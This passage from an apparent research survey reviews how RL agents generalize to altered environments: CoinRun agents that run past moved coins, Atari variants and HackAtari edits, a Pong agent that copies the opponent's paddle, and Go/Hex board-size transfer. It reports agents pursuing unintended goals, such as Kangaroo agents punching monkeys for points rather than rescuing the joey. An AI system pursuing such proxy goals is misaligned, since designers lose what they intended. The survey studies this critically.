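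Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different learning algorithm, a network with memory, and a pool of almost 100 million training levels. They averaged the results over ten training runs. Even with that many levels, agents trained with the coin always at the end again ran past it when it was somewhere else. But when the researchers spread the coins over the last 20 percent of the level in training, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, including parts where they had never seen one. Because the researchers placed coins in steps of 10 percent of the level's length, about two-thirds of these training levels had the coin short of the end, and an agent that ran past it got no reward.

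### Collecting the coin by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still collect it quite often, because the coin may lie in its path. Shah and colleagues tested whether the agent was ignoring the coin by making the coin invisible. The agent trained with the coin at the end of the level earned almost the same reward as when it could see the coin, which is strong evidence that it was not steering towards the coin.

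In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested the same interpretation in another way. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, as Koch and colleagues had, and ran it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, which on its own looks like partial success.

Their baseline, however, got the coin in 55.50 percent. It switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down, regardless of what is on the screen. A *Fortune* article about the research (Kahn, 2023) describes it as performing random actions, but truly random play would include moving left and standing still. The baseline crudely implements the goal that the trained agent is suspected of having.

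Training therefore added only 3.63 percentage points to what an agent gets by blindly heading right. With 50,000 test levels, the difference is too large to be luck in the choice of levels. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent was just better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The figures are also consistent with a weak preference for the coin, but the agent's behaviour suggests it had none. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in view behind it.

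The network may not detect the coin at all. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a CoinRun agent could ask for help from a second agent trained on levels with moved coins. It asked when its action probabilities indicated uncertainty. Most of its requests came at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and it rarely asked when it came across the coin. It collected more coins when it asked at random moments instead.

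Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when the second agent should take over. One controller received the screen image as input. It switched to the second agent 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's internal features. It switched 6.1 percent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 percent without it, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the first agent's features do not represent the coin at all.

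That conclusion is a little too strong, since the second controller may have failed to use information that was there. Koch and colleagues found that the end wall had the most effect on their agent's prediction of future reward, but that the coin occasionally affected it too. In either case, monitoring the agent's confidence would have given little warning, because its confidence was lowest after the mistake.

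### Which goal the agent learns

Koch and colleagues suggest that agents in CoinRun learn to go right, rather than to seek the coin, because "go right" is such a simple rule for choosing actions. They found a similar result in mazes. An agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner still went to that corner at test time, when the cheese was somewhere else.

However, a single goal does not describe one of the maze agents well. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network from the same research group, trained with the cheese anywhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. In some mazes the network went to the cheese, and in others it went to the corner instead.

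In another maze experiment, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem placed at random, so it could not rely on position. When they then made it choose between a yellow star and a red gem, it nearly always went for the star, so colour had mattered more than shape. In a much larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, some with one target and some with two in succession. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. In these tests, however, shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did, and a cross was the most influential shape. The two studies used different objects and training, so the yellow star result does not show a general preference for colour.

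Brown and Young also tested whether it makes sense to speak of goals at all. For each agent, they gave every object a score and assumed that the agent would more often choose the higher-scoring object of a pair. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the others. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required this. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, so an agent's latest task is not enough to predict its behaviour on new tasks.

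An agent can learn an unintended goal even if that goal only partly matches the intended one in training. Koch and colleagues built a maze game in which the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key. At test time there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen.

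### Proposed remedies

Varying the coin's position is an easy remedy once someone has noticed the problem, but Shah and colleagues point out that designers may not know in advance which features to vary. Armstrong and colleagues propose a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) for an agent that has finished its original training and then meets levels where it receives no reward information.

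The agent first explores 50 levels with moved coins and saves images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compares these with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produces two possible reward functions that both fit the training data. In CoinRun, one rewards reaching the right-hand end and the other rewards getting the coin. A person looks at one typical image for each function and picks the correct function, which provides a single bit of information. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward. A "prudent" version skips the human choice and maximizes the average of the two functions.

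| Agent | What it aims for | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard | Original training reward | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | Average of the two possible rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE | Reward chosen by a person | 71.70% |

ACE solved 12.57 percentage points more levels than the standard agent, but it still missed the coin in 28 percent of levels. Armstrong and colleagues describe the gain as more than fourfold because they compare margins over the baseline, which were 16.20 points for ACE and 3.63 for the standard agent. The result is not zero-shot, because the ACE agent explored and trained on levels of the new kind before the test.

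Armstrong and his co-author Rebecca Gorman also have a commercial interest in the method. They founded Aligned AI, the company that developed ACE, and Kahn reports that the company had a patent pending and had just raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million. The paper describes the algorithm as proprietary and does not explain how it generates the two reward functions, which makes the result hard for others to check.

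Abdel Sadek and colleagues try to prevent the problem during the original training. Their method uses regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's actual score. A mouse that heads for the corner instead of the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere. A program that favours high-regret levels will therefore show the agent more levels like these, without anyone having to identify the unintended goal.

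In theory this works for any mix of levels. An agent that can see the whole level could play every level with no regret. If training brings its worst-case regret within a small amount ε of zero, its average score on any mix of levels is within ε of the best possible. In the corner experiment, all the regret-based methods worked when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10 percent.

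The method still depends on a correct reward in the unusual levels and on some way of finding those levels. Programs that only replayed levels from the training generator could not help when the generator never produced levels where the two goals differed. A program that edited levels still worked in that case, if its edits could move the cheese away from the corner. Estimating the best possible score is also hard. In a game of keys and chests, the level-editing program used the agent's highest score so far on each level as its estimate, and its agents did worse than agents trained the ordinary way.

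## Atari games with altered modes, colours and speeds

Atari games let researchers test agents on changes that other people chose decades earlier for other reasons, whereas researchers moved CoinRun's coin because they suspected that this would expose a weakness. Many Atari 2600 cartridges held several versions of a game, and the player picked one with the console's game-select and difficulty switches. In the default version of Freeway, for example, a chicken has 2 minutes and 16 seconds to cross ten lanes of traffic as often as it can. Other modes have heavier traffic or cars whose speeds vary. The difficulty switch determines whether a chicken that gets hit goes back one lane or all the way to the kerb.

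For years the research emulator offered only the default version of each game. Machado and colleagues added the other modes and difficulties in the same release that introduced sticky actions. In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) argue that these variants make a fair test because AI researchers did not design them, and so could not favour changes that suit or break a particular agent. The games' designers wanted to teach and challenge human players, and several manuals recommended learning the default game first. Skills from the default game should therefore be useful in the variants.

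Many variants are meant to be harder than the default game, so an agent's score on a variant should be compared with the score of a similar agent trained on that variant from the start.

### DQN on unfamiliar variants

Farebrother and colleagues made this comparison for a few variants of four games. They trained DQN agents on the default version for 50 million frames and tested them zero-shot on a variant. They trained other DQN agents on the variant itself for the same number of frames. The table shows average scores for three of the variants.

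| Game | Change | Trained on default | Trained on variant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Cars vary in speed | 15.8 | 29.9 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | The player's shields move | 258.9 | 753.6 | 34% |
| Hero | Play starts at level 5 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 | 6% |

The Freeway result is the most informative because the variant uses the same sprites (the small images that make up the cars and the chicken), so the agent saw no unfamiliar objects. It still made only about half as many crossings as an agent trained at the new speeds. In Hero, the default agent may rarely have reached level 5 in training. If so, its failure resembles that of the Procgen agents that practised a fixed sequence of levels.

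Farebrother and colleagues then trained agents on the default games with L2 regularization and dropout. This improved zero-shot play on some variants but lowered the score on the default game. Regularization helped more when the network was fine-tuned on a variant, as DQN then needed much less new experience than it did from scratch. The network had evidently learned features useful in both versions, even where its policy failed.

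### All the variants of three games

Rusu and colleagues tested every version of three of these games: 32 of Space Invaders, 24 of Breakout and 16 of Freeway, for a total of 72 including the three defaults. They used Rainbow-IQN, an improved successor to DQN, with sticky actions, and trained separate agents on each version for 200 million frames. They then ran the agents trained on the default versions on the other 69 and expressed each score as a percentage of the score achieved by the agents trained on that version.

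The median result was 58 percent in Breakout, 9 percent in Space Invaders and 3 percent in Freeway. The table shows raw scores for some of the variants. Its last two columns give scores for the default agents after 10 million frames of fine-tuning and for new agents trained for the same number of frames.

| Variant | Specialist | Default agent, zero-shot | Default agent, fine-tuned | New agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
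| Freeway, hit chicken returns to kerb | 33.1 | 33.1 | 33.3 | 16.9 |
| Freeway, cars vary in speed | 33.3 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 21.9 |
| Freeway, heavier traffic | 25.8 | 0.4 | 23.6 | 5.9 |
| Breakout, against the clock | 72 | 117 | 112 | 82 |
| Breakout, invisible bricks | 247 | 22 | 70 | 6 |
| Space Invaders, zigzagging bombs | 2,250 | 1,243 | 2,821 | 276 |
| Space Invaders, wider player's cannon | 1,939 | 106 | 1,499 | 315 |
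| Space Invaders, all five changes | 600 | 15 | 205 | 61 |

Some of these agents transferred well, which the earlier study could easily have missed because it tested few variants. But the visual size of a change does not reliably predict its effect on an agent's score. When the cannon in Space Invaders was widened, which alters only a few pixels but makes the player easier to hit, the agent's score fell by 95 percent.

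The default agent fell further behind the specialists when variants combined more changes. The designers of Space Invaders built its variants from five on-off changes: a wider cannon, moving shields, zigzagging bombs, faster bombs and invisible invaders. The default agent averaged 27 percent of the specialists' score on variants with one change, 14 percent with two, 9 percent with three, 7 percent with four and 3 percent with all five.

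Rusu and colleagues studied these combinations with analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among its possible causes. In all three games, the effect of one change depended on which others were present. Sending the chicken back to the kerb did not lower the agent's score in ordinary Freeway traffic, presumably because the agent seldom got hit. When the cars also varied in speed, the same change lowered the score from 55 to 39 percent of the specialists'.

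The statistics somewhat overstate how much the changes interact, because the analysis used raw scores. Moving shields lowered the Space Invaders agent's score of 2,168 by 1,740 points, and faster bombs lowered it by 1,908. Together they cannot remove 3,648 points from a score of 2,168, so the analysis would find an interaction even if each change always removed the same proportion of the score.

The specialists are also an uneven standard. In Breakout against the clock, new agents did better after 10 million frames than the specialists had after 200 million, so the default agent's 163 percent there is less impressive than it looks. The default Space Invaders agent was clearly not near the limit after its first 200 million frames, since another 10 million on the default game with retuned training settings raised its score from 2,168 points to 33,090.

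Fine-tuning beat both zero-shot play and training from scratch for the same length in 65 of the 69 variants. It sometimes failed badly. In one heavy-traffic version of Freeway, the fine-tuned agents never got across, while the specialists averaged 27 crossings.

Rainbow-IQN was a stronger algorithm than DQN and trained for four times as long, but about the same share of its skill carried over to the game variants. With varying car speeds, it reached 55 percent of the specialists' score, compared with 53 percent for DQN. With moving shields, it reached 26 percent, compared with 34 percent for DQN. The comparison covers only two variants, but it gives no sign that better play on the default game led to better generalization.

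### A rectangle on the screen

The console's variants mostly change how a game works. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2019) changed only the picture in Breakout, so the ball, paddle and bricks behaved as before. They made four versions. One had a brick-sized rectangle in the background, another had a square that moved between three places, a third had green lines, and the fourth had diagonal stripes on the left.

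Gamrian and Goldberg's agent used A3C, a policy-gradient method that learns from many copies of the game at once. It scored over 400 points on ordinary Breakout but at most 3 on the altered versions, barely more than the 1.7 that random play earns. They did not test people, but a faint pattern behind the bricks seems very unlikely to reduce a good player to that level.

Fine-tuning did not help either, whether it adjusted the whole network, froze some layers, or restarted some layers from random weights. Each attempt used 60 million frames of training. At best, the trained network learned the altered game as fast as a new network. In the version with the rectangle, new networks reliably passed 300 points, while the trained ones struggled to reach 200.

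Gamrian and Goldberg blame overfitting, but this does not explain why fine-tuning worked so much better for Farebrother's and Rusu's agents. Exploration may be part of the reason. Rusu and colleagues began fine-tuning by filling the agent's memory with random play. An A3C agent instead collects data by following its policy, and once that policy strongly favours a few actions, the agent rarely tries others. No experiment has isolated this factor, and the studies also differ in their algorithms and in how they changed the games.

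### Translating the picture back

To adapt an agent to an altered game, Gamrian and Goldberg keep its policy unchanged and modify its input. A second network, the translator G, turns each frame t of the altered game into a frame of the original. The policy π then chooses its action from the translated frame, so the agent plays π(G(t)) instead of π(t).

The difficulty is that nobody has matching pairs of frames from which to learn G. The researchers therefore used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. Training rewards the first network for fooling the second. This ensures that the output looks like ordinary Breakout, but a translator could satisfy it by producing the same convincing frame every time. To prevent this, a second translator H converts frames in the opposite direction, and training pushes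 both towards

H(G(t)) ≈ t and G(H(s)) ≈ s

where s is a frame of the original game. A frame that has been translated there and back should return unchanged, so the translation has to preserve the positions of the ball and paddle.

An untrained agent collected 100,000 frames from each altered game to train the translator. An agent that scored 302 on ordinary Breakout then scored between 300 and 362 on the four altered games, although the translator sometimes lost the ball or smudged the bricks. Training that agent had taken 43 million frames. Each score comes from a single test game. The method isn't strictly zero-shot, since the translator learned from the new game and the researchers selected the version that earned the most points there.

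Road Fighter is a Nintendo racing game with four levels that share the same rules but have different scenery and roads. An agent that scored over 10,000 on the first level scored zero on each of the others. With image-to-image translation, it scored 5,350 on levels 2 and 3 and 2,050 on level 4, using about 250,000 frames of play per level. An agent trained from scratch needed between 12 and 31 million frames to match those scores.

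The translator could only paint objects that appeared in the first level. Later levels contain coloured cars that are worth 1,000 points when the player touches them. The translator painted these cars red, like the ordinary traffic, so the agent avoided them. To overcome such errors, the researchers recorded five games by the translated agent on each level, trained a new agent to imitate them, and then continued its training with ordinary reinforcement learning. This agent passed 10,000 points on all three levels after 13 to 39 million frames, compared with 54 to 159 million when training from scratch.

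Translation therefore handles changes in appearance when a corresponding frame exists in the original game. It does not help when the cars move at new speeds, because the policy would still respond wrongly even though each translated frame would be accurate.

### Positions that play can never reach

The modes and the altered pictures each change an entire game. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) wanted to change one detail at a time, so in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* they rebuilt the Atari game Amidar as Intervenidar, a program that let them edit the starting position. The player in Amidar walks along a grid of line segments, earns points the first time it covers each segment, and has to avoid five enemies.

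Witty and colleagues divide a game's possible states, or positions, into three groups. On-policy states occur when the agent plays in its usual way from the usual start. Off-policy states can occur in ordinary play, but only if someone plays differently from the agent. Unreachable states make sense under the rules, but no sequence of moves leads to them from the usual start. For example, an Amidar board with one distant segment already filled in at the start of the game is unreachable.

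An agent may score well on off-policy states because it remembers them. It could have visited many of them while exploring during training, and an outside tester usually cannot check. Unreachable states rule out this explanation because the agent cannot have visited them.

The researchers created off-policy states by letting four people or a different agent play for a while before handing control to the tested agent, or by making the tested agent take 10 or 20 random actions. They created unreachable states by removing enemies, moving an enemy along its track, adding a segment, filling in up to four segments, or changing the player's starting position.

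The agent, an improved DQN, did worst when segments were already filled in or when it started in a new place. It mostly stood still and often lost before covering a single segment. In one example, filling in a single segment cut its reward to about a tenth, even though this left it slightly closer to finishing the level. The agent consistently overestimated how many points it would earn from off-policy and unreachable states, but its estimates in the ordinary game were about right.

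To check how difficult the altered conditions were, Witty and colleagues trained other agents under each one. These agents reached 77 percent of the normal score with segments filled in and 90 percent with random starting places, so both conditions were quite playable. With enemies removed, even the agent trained that way reached only 14 percent. The reason is unclear, so that test provides little evidence about generalization.

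More varied training helped most. An agent that began every training episode with 50 random actions beat the standard agent in every condition and scored nearly twice as high in all the unreachable ones. Halving the size of the large layers near the end of the network also helped, which fits Trumpp and colleagues' suspicion that such layers are a problem in Procgen agents. Training until the score stopped improving made generalization slightly worse.

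The study used one game, in a deterministic version with a fixed start, the conditions that most encourage memorization. Its agents also learned from pixels, and Witty and colleagues acknowledge that agents with a different representation can cope with comparable changes. They cite Schema Networks, an agent that reasons about objects in Breakout.

### What the old results imply for newer agents

The agents in these experiments were small networks, each trained on one version of one game. Training on several versions is an obvious remedy, and Rusu and colleagues found some support for it when they tested all their specialists on each other's variants. The default agent was often not the best available. A policy drawn at random from the three best specialists for a variant, excluding the one trained on it, reached a median of over 40 percent in all three games. Finding those three requires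 some play on the new variant.

*Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* trained each agent on several variants of a game and tested it on the rest. It used the IMPALA training algorithm, not the IMPALA network from the Procgen experiments. With total training data fixed, agents that had seen more variants generalized better, and some of the advantage remained after 200 million frames of fine-tuning. Larger networks became essential as the number of variants grew. Both findings agree with those from Procgen.

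Training on other games also helps, at least when fine-tuning follows. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) tests this on Farebrother's variants of Freeway, Hero and Breakout. A large network first learned from recorded play of 40 Atari games in their default modes, then trained on each variant for 3 million frames. It clearly outperformed an identical network that started from scratch and a DQN agent that had trained on the variant for 50 million frames. Each variant had only two runs, and the same approach did not work well on Space Invaders, which was not among the original 40 games.

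*Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from fine-tuning experiments that a new mode is hardly a new task for networks like these, so it uses entirely different games as its main test. Gamrian and Goldberg's finding that fine-tuning is useless therefore does not hold for agents in general, and their contemporaries had already obtained better results.

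The zero-shot failures are harder to attribute to the older methods of the time. An agent can score near zero before fine-tuning and do well after it, as happened in Freeway with heavier traffic. Moving from DQN to Rainbow-IQN did not remove the problem, and training on one version of a game still gives an agent no incentive to ignore details that never vary. The old scores don't establish how badly a particular newer agent will do, or how well people would play the same variants. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues later tested a wider range of agents, alongside human players, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*.

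## Atari games made easier: agents and people compared

A lower score on a harder version of an Atari game may mean only that the game is harder for everyone. Blüml and colleagues avoided this problem by making games easier. They trained agents on the original games, tested them on the simplified ones, and asked people to play both.

### Editing the console's memory

The Atari 2600 stores the changing parts of a game, such as the position of the ball, in 128 bytes of working memory. The rules are in the cartridge's program, which is machine code and hard to rewrite. HackAtari, the tool used in the study, overwrites values in the working memory while the game runs and leaves the program unchanged. To stop a car, for example, it can keep resetting the car's position. The program then draws the car and checks for collisions as usual.

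The first release, described in *HackAtari* (2024), had 50 variations of 16 games. The study by Blüml and colleagues lists 32 variations of 17 games in its appendix, though it gives the total as 30 in one place.

The tool can only change what a game keeps in memory, so most of its edits remove or freeze something. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) point out in *JAXtari* that the tool can stop monkeys from appearing in the platform game Kangaroo but cannot move the ladders. This limitation suits a study of simplified games, because removing a threat usually makes a game easier.

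### Reading the opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and each scores a point when the other misses. The console controls one paddle and the agent controls the other. The agent's score is its own points minus its opponent's, and ranges from −21 to 21.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found the Pong shortcut in an earlier paper from the same research group, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained PPO agents on the screen image for 20 million frames, with sticky actions. These agents averaged 16.4 points, compared with 14.6 for the human reference and −20.7 for random play. The researchers also trained agents on a list of objects instead of an image, and converted their policies into decision trees, which are readable series of yes-or-no questions. One of the Pong trees based its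 moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and used little information about the ball.

The tree could play well this way because the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a slight delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded the heights of the paddle and ball every ten frames over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6 percent. An agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle is therefore nearly always lined up with the ball. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

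*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes experiments with a home-made Pong that had two kinds of opponent. One always tracked the ball, while the other moved at random whenever the ball was heading towards the agent. The second was surprisingly hard to learn against, and the basic agent never got above 15 points against it in 10,000 rounds of training. The paper suggests that agents trained against the first opponent use its paddle as an extra sign of where the ball is.

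Delfosse and colleagues tested the idea with two HackAtari edits that prevent an agent from using the opponent's paddle to predict where the ball is going. One makes the opponent invisible, though it keeps playing. The other stops the opponent from moving after it returns the ball.

In an invented example, the opponent hits the ball at height 60 and stays there. The ball bounces off a wall and reaches the agent's side at height 140. An agent that watches the ball will be in the right place, but one that copies the opponent's height will be 80 pixels away, too far to reach the ball with a paddle 16 pixels tall.

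The trained agents played much worse with either edit. With the opponent hidden, the PPO agents that learned from images and the agents that learned from object lists both fell to the level of random play. DQN agents had similar drops. The agents in the later study trained ten times as long, for 200 million frames. Blüml and colleagues report that these agents also failed to catch the ball when the opponent was easier to beat.

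Hiding the paddle is weak evidence on its own, since the Pong agents might have failed just because the screen looked unfamiliar. In Breakout, a small rectangle in the background was enough to ruin an agent's play. The opponent that stops moving is a better test, because everything on the screen looks the same and only the relation between the paddle and the ball has changed.

Delfosse and colleagues also trained an agent with the opponent removed from its object list. It played well both in ordinary Pong and with the opponent hidden, so a player doesn't need to see the opponent to do well. Because this control used objects rather than images, it doesn't directly show that the image-based agents relied on the same shortcut, but the way they failed supports that inference well.

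### Why importance maps missed the shortcut

An importance map marks the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. Delfosse and colleagues made such maps for their PPO and DQN agents in Pong. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent that plays the game properly.

The maps are misleading because they show that a region matters but not what the network uses it for. An agent might use the ball to tell when a shot is coming and the opponent's paddle to decide where to put its own paddle. Its map would look much like that of an agent that tracks the ball and watches the opponent for an opening. In ordinary play, the ball and the opponent's paddle are also almost never at very different heights, so it is hard to tell which one the agent follows.

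An earlier set of maps looked quite different and led to a different explanation. The agent in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time. As the ball approached, the agent's map highlighted little besides its own paddle. The ball stood out only after the agent had hit a winning shot, when neither paddle could affect the result. The paper's explanation is that the ball and the opponent move deterministically, so the agent hardly needs to watch them.

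That explanation may hold for that agent, but it is less likely for the agents of Delfosse and colleagues, because sticky actions disrupt memorized timing. In both papers the maps fitted a reasonable account of how the agent played, but testing one of those accounts required changing the game.

More recent work also shows that an agent can score well at Pong without an accurate model of how the ball behaves. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* examined five agents that had trained with a world model, a network that predicts the next screen. All five scored about as well as their published versions. But when their world models generated whole games, those games contained errors in how the ball moved, whether objects were visible, and how the game responded to actions.

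### Freeway without traffic

In Freeway, one of the HackAtari edits stops the cars. A person would see that there is nothing left to dodge and walk straight across, but the trained agents still did badly.

This failure is harder to explain than the one in Pong, because there is no single obvious cue that the agents might have used instead of the right one. The cars always moved in training, so the agents had no experience of stationary cars. An agent may stop to let a car pass and then wait forever, the kind of endless repetition that Keshari suspected in some Procgen agents. This could not explain failures by agents that sample their actions.

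The console's own variant, in which cars move at varying speeds, might have been harder for people too, but an empty road or one with parked cars is easy.

### Fifteen games, agents and people

Blüml and colleagues compared agents and people on 15 of the 17 games. The agents trained on the original games for 200 million frames and had no further training before the test. The people practised the original game and then played the simplified version. The study was completed by 160 people. The appendix says the researchers kept the data of 128, but the paper also gives the number of participants as 134.

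People's scores rose clearly in 11 games and slightly in two, and fell in the other two. The agents' scores mostly fell. Of the agents that learned from pixels, IMPALA lost the least, but its score still dropped by more than half in 10 of the 15 games. Agents that worked from lists of objects also had trouble with some of the changes.

The human scores are a check on whether the games really got easier. One of the two games where people didn't improve was Ms. Pac-Man, whose variant has a different maze. The new maze isn't obviously simpler, and a person who has just learned good routes through the old one has to find new ones. The agents' losses in those two games are therefore weak evidence about whether they rely on shortcuts. But even if IMPALA lost more than half its score in both, it also did so in at least eight of the 13 games where people improved.

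Averaged across the games, IMPALA's score remained superhuman on the simplified versions. Some Atari agents start so far ahead of people that they can lose most of their score and still be ahead. Agent57, for example, scored 27 times the human level in Breakout, so it could lose 90 percent of its score and still be at 2.7 times that level. The paper's title, which says that such agents are "not even close" to human intelligence, is therefore a claim about how they respond to change, since the best of them still outscored people.

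### Practice, instructions and frozen networks

The human gains may partly reflect practice. Everyone played the simplified version second, and beginners at an arcade game improve quickly, so they would probably have done better the second time even if the game had not changed. Researchers usually separate the two effects by having half the participants play the simplified version first, or by having a separate group play the original twice. Without such a control, the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the easier game, and the two slight improvements could be due to practice alone.

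People also had information that the agents lacked, because they were shown a text describing the change. Someone who reads that the cars have stopped knows what to do before the game starts, while an agent has to work it out from the screen. People also already know about roads and balls from everyday life.

The third difference is that people can learn during the test. They can try something, see it fail and do something else, while an agent's network stays fixed. Fine-tuning had helped agents recover in several of the console's own variants, so the pixel-based agents might also recover quickly on the simplified games if they could keep training. The comparison is therefore a fair test of how people and agents cope with surprises, but not of how fast each could learn the new version.

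These objections weaken the claim about people more than the claim about agents. Each agent's drop in score is relative to its own score on the original game, so it doesn't depend on how much the participants practised or what they read. An agent that had learned to follow the ball should do at least as well against an opponent that barely moves.

A lower score can also have causes other than a misleading cue. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Punching monkeys earns more points than the rescue, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. If HackAtari removes the monkeys, such an agent loses its main source of points. The agent learned to earn points, but points were a poor measure of what the game's designers wanted. The same change would help a person who was already trying to climb.

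### Rebuilding the games

The same group has since repeated the test on a wider range of changes. *JAXtari* describes a rewrite of more than 45 Atari games that runs on graphics processors. A PPO agent can train from images for 100 million steps in under an hour on a single processor, so researchers can look for a shortcut, change the training and check the result in one day. Because the rules are now in readable code, researchers can move Kangaroo's ladders, replace the artwork, or penalize the player for punching.

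For the main experiment, the group trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games, by default for 10 million steps with three runs per game, then tested them on modified versions without further training. Scores fell in most combinations of game and change, including some where the change made the game easier and some where it affected only the artwork. A few scores rose. The result agrees with the earlier study, but the two studies share some authors, and this one used much shorter training and included no new comparison with people.

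The rewritten games are not exact copies. To check them, the group used language models to compare the code with the original manuals, had people play both versions side by side, and compared how agents learned on each. Agents learned similarly on both and even found the same shortcuts, for example in Kangaroo. But *JAXtari* reports that a policy trained on one version cannot be transferred directly to the other, because small differences in timing or random numbers are enough to disrupt it. If so, an agent can fail on a game that a person would mistake for the one it trained on.

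The paper interprets lower scores more cautiously than the 2025 study does. It warns that some modifications change the goal, the difficulty or the best strategy, and recommends reporting these separately from changes in appearance and from simplifications. It also suggests varying the artwork and physics during training, which the new code makes easy, but does not test whether this would stop agents from relying on shortcuts.

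## Hex and Go on boards of a different size

The altered Atari games all kept the same screen size, so an agent could always choose an action, even a bad one. In board games, a new size can prevent a trained network from running. People rarely have this difficulty. Beginners at Go often start on a 9 by 9 board and later move to the full 19 by 19, as Fujita (2024) points out in *AlphaViT*.

Many strong programs for such games resemble AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. AlphaZero's network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and a value, an estimate of who will win. A tree search then explores the more likely moves several turns ahead and uses the values to judge the positions it reaches. The program trains by playing against itself, and the network learns to predict the moves the search rated highest and the final results.

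### Which networks accept a new board

A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each input. If such a layer calculates the value of a 9x9 Go position from one number per point, it has 81 weights. A 13x13 board has 169 points, so the layer has no weights for the other 88 and cannot calculate a value. AlphaZero's network ends in fully connected layers. Rigaux and Kashima (2024) note in *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* that a network trained on 19x19 Go therefore cannot play on 13x13, although the two games are so similar.

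Convolution does not have this limit, because it applies the same small filters at every point on a board of any size. Gao, Yan and colleagues used this property in their 2018 paper *A Transferable Neural Network for Hex*. Nearly all of their network's roughly 186,000 weights belong to shared filters. Only one of its two value outputs depends on board size, and the program does not use that output on sizes the network was not trained on.

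Predicting moves with filters is straightforward, because the network needs one score per cell. A value is harder, because the network has to reduce the whole board to a single number. One solution is global pooling, which averages each pattern over the board, as Impoola did with the screen in Procgen. But an average hides the size of the board. If a player leads by a tenth of the points, that is about 8 points on a 9x9 board and 36 on a 19x19 board. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, dealt with this in KataGo, an open-source Go program. For a board of width b, the part of the network that estimates the winner and the score receives three versions of each average m:

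m,  m · (b − 14) / 10,  m · ((b − 14)² − 10) / 100

Here 14 is the midpoint of the training sizes, 9 to 19. The squared term accounts for scores growing with the area of the board.

A graph network also accepts any board size. It represents the position as nodes joined by edges, and each node repeatedly combines its own information with that of its neighbours. In *From Images to Connections* (Keller, Blüml and colleagues, 2023), the Hex graph has a node for each empty cell and one for each of a player's two borders. When either player takes a cell, its node is removed, and if the cell went to the player whose borders are in the graph, the node's neighbours are linked to each other. Two empty cells at opposite ends of a long chain of that player's stones can therefore be neighbours in the graph.

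Fujita's program uses a transformer, which treats the points of the board as a list of variable length. A single network of this type can play several games on boards of different sizes.

### Connections across the board

A network that accepts a larger board may still play badly on it. In a typical convolutional network, each layer passes information one point further. A network with six residual blocks of two layers each can pass it about 12 points, while opposite edges of a 19x19 board are 18 points apart. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained networks, warns that a six-block network cannot connect information from across the whole board and may misplay fights between very large groups. Global pooling adds board-wide averages but loses the positions of the stones. *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) proposes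 applying the same layers more times on a larger map, which extends their reach without adding weights.

Having enough layers does not guarantee that a network will use distant information correctly. Keller and colleagues trained three networks on 11x11 Hex for 110 hours each, through self-play with a version of DQN. One was a graph network, one was based on Gao's design, and one was a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image and then enlarges it. They then built test positions on boards from 8x8 to 25x25. In some, the opponent threatened to connect along one side, and the right move was to block at the bottom left. In others, a cell at the top left was empty, so there was no threat and blocking wasted a turn.

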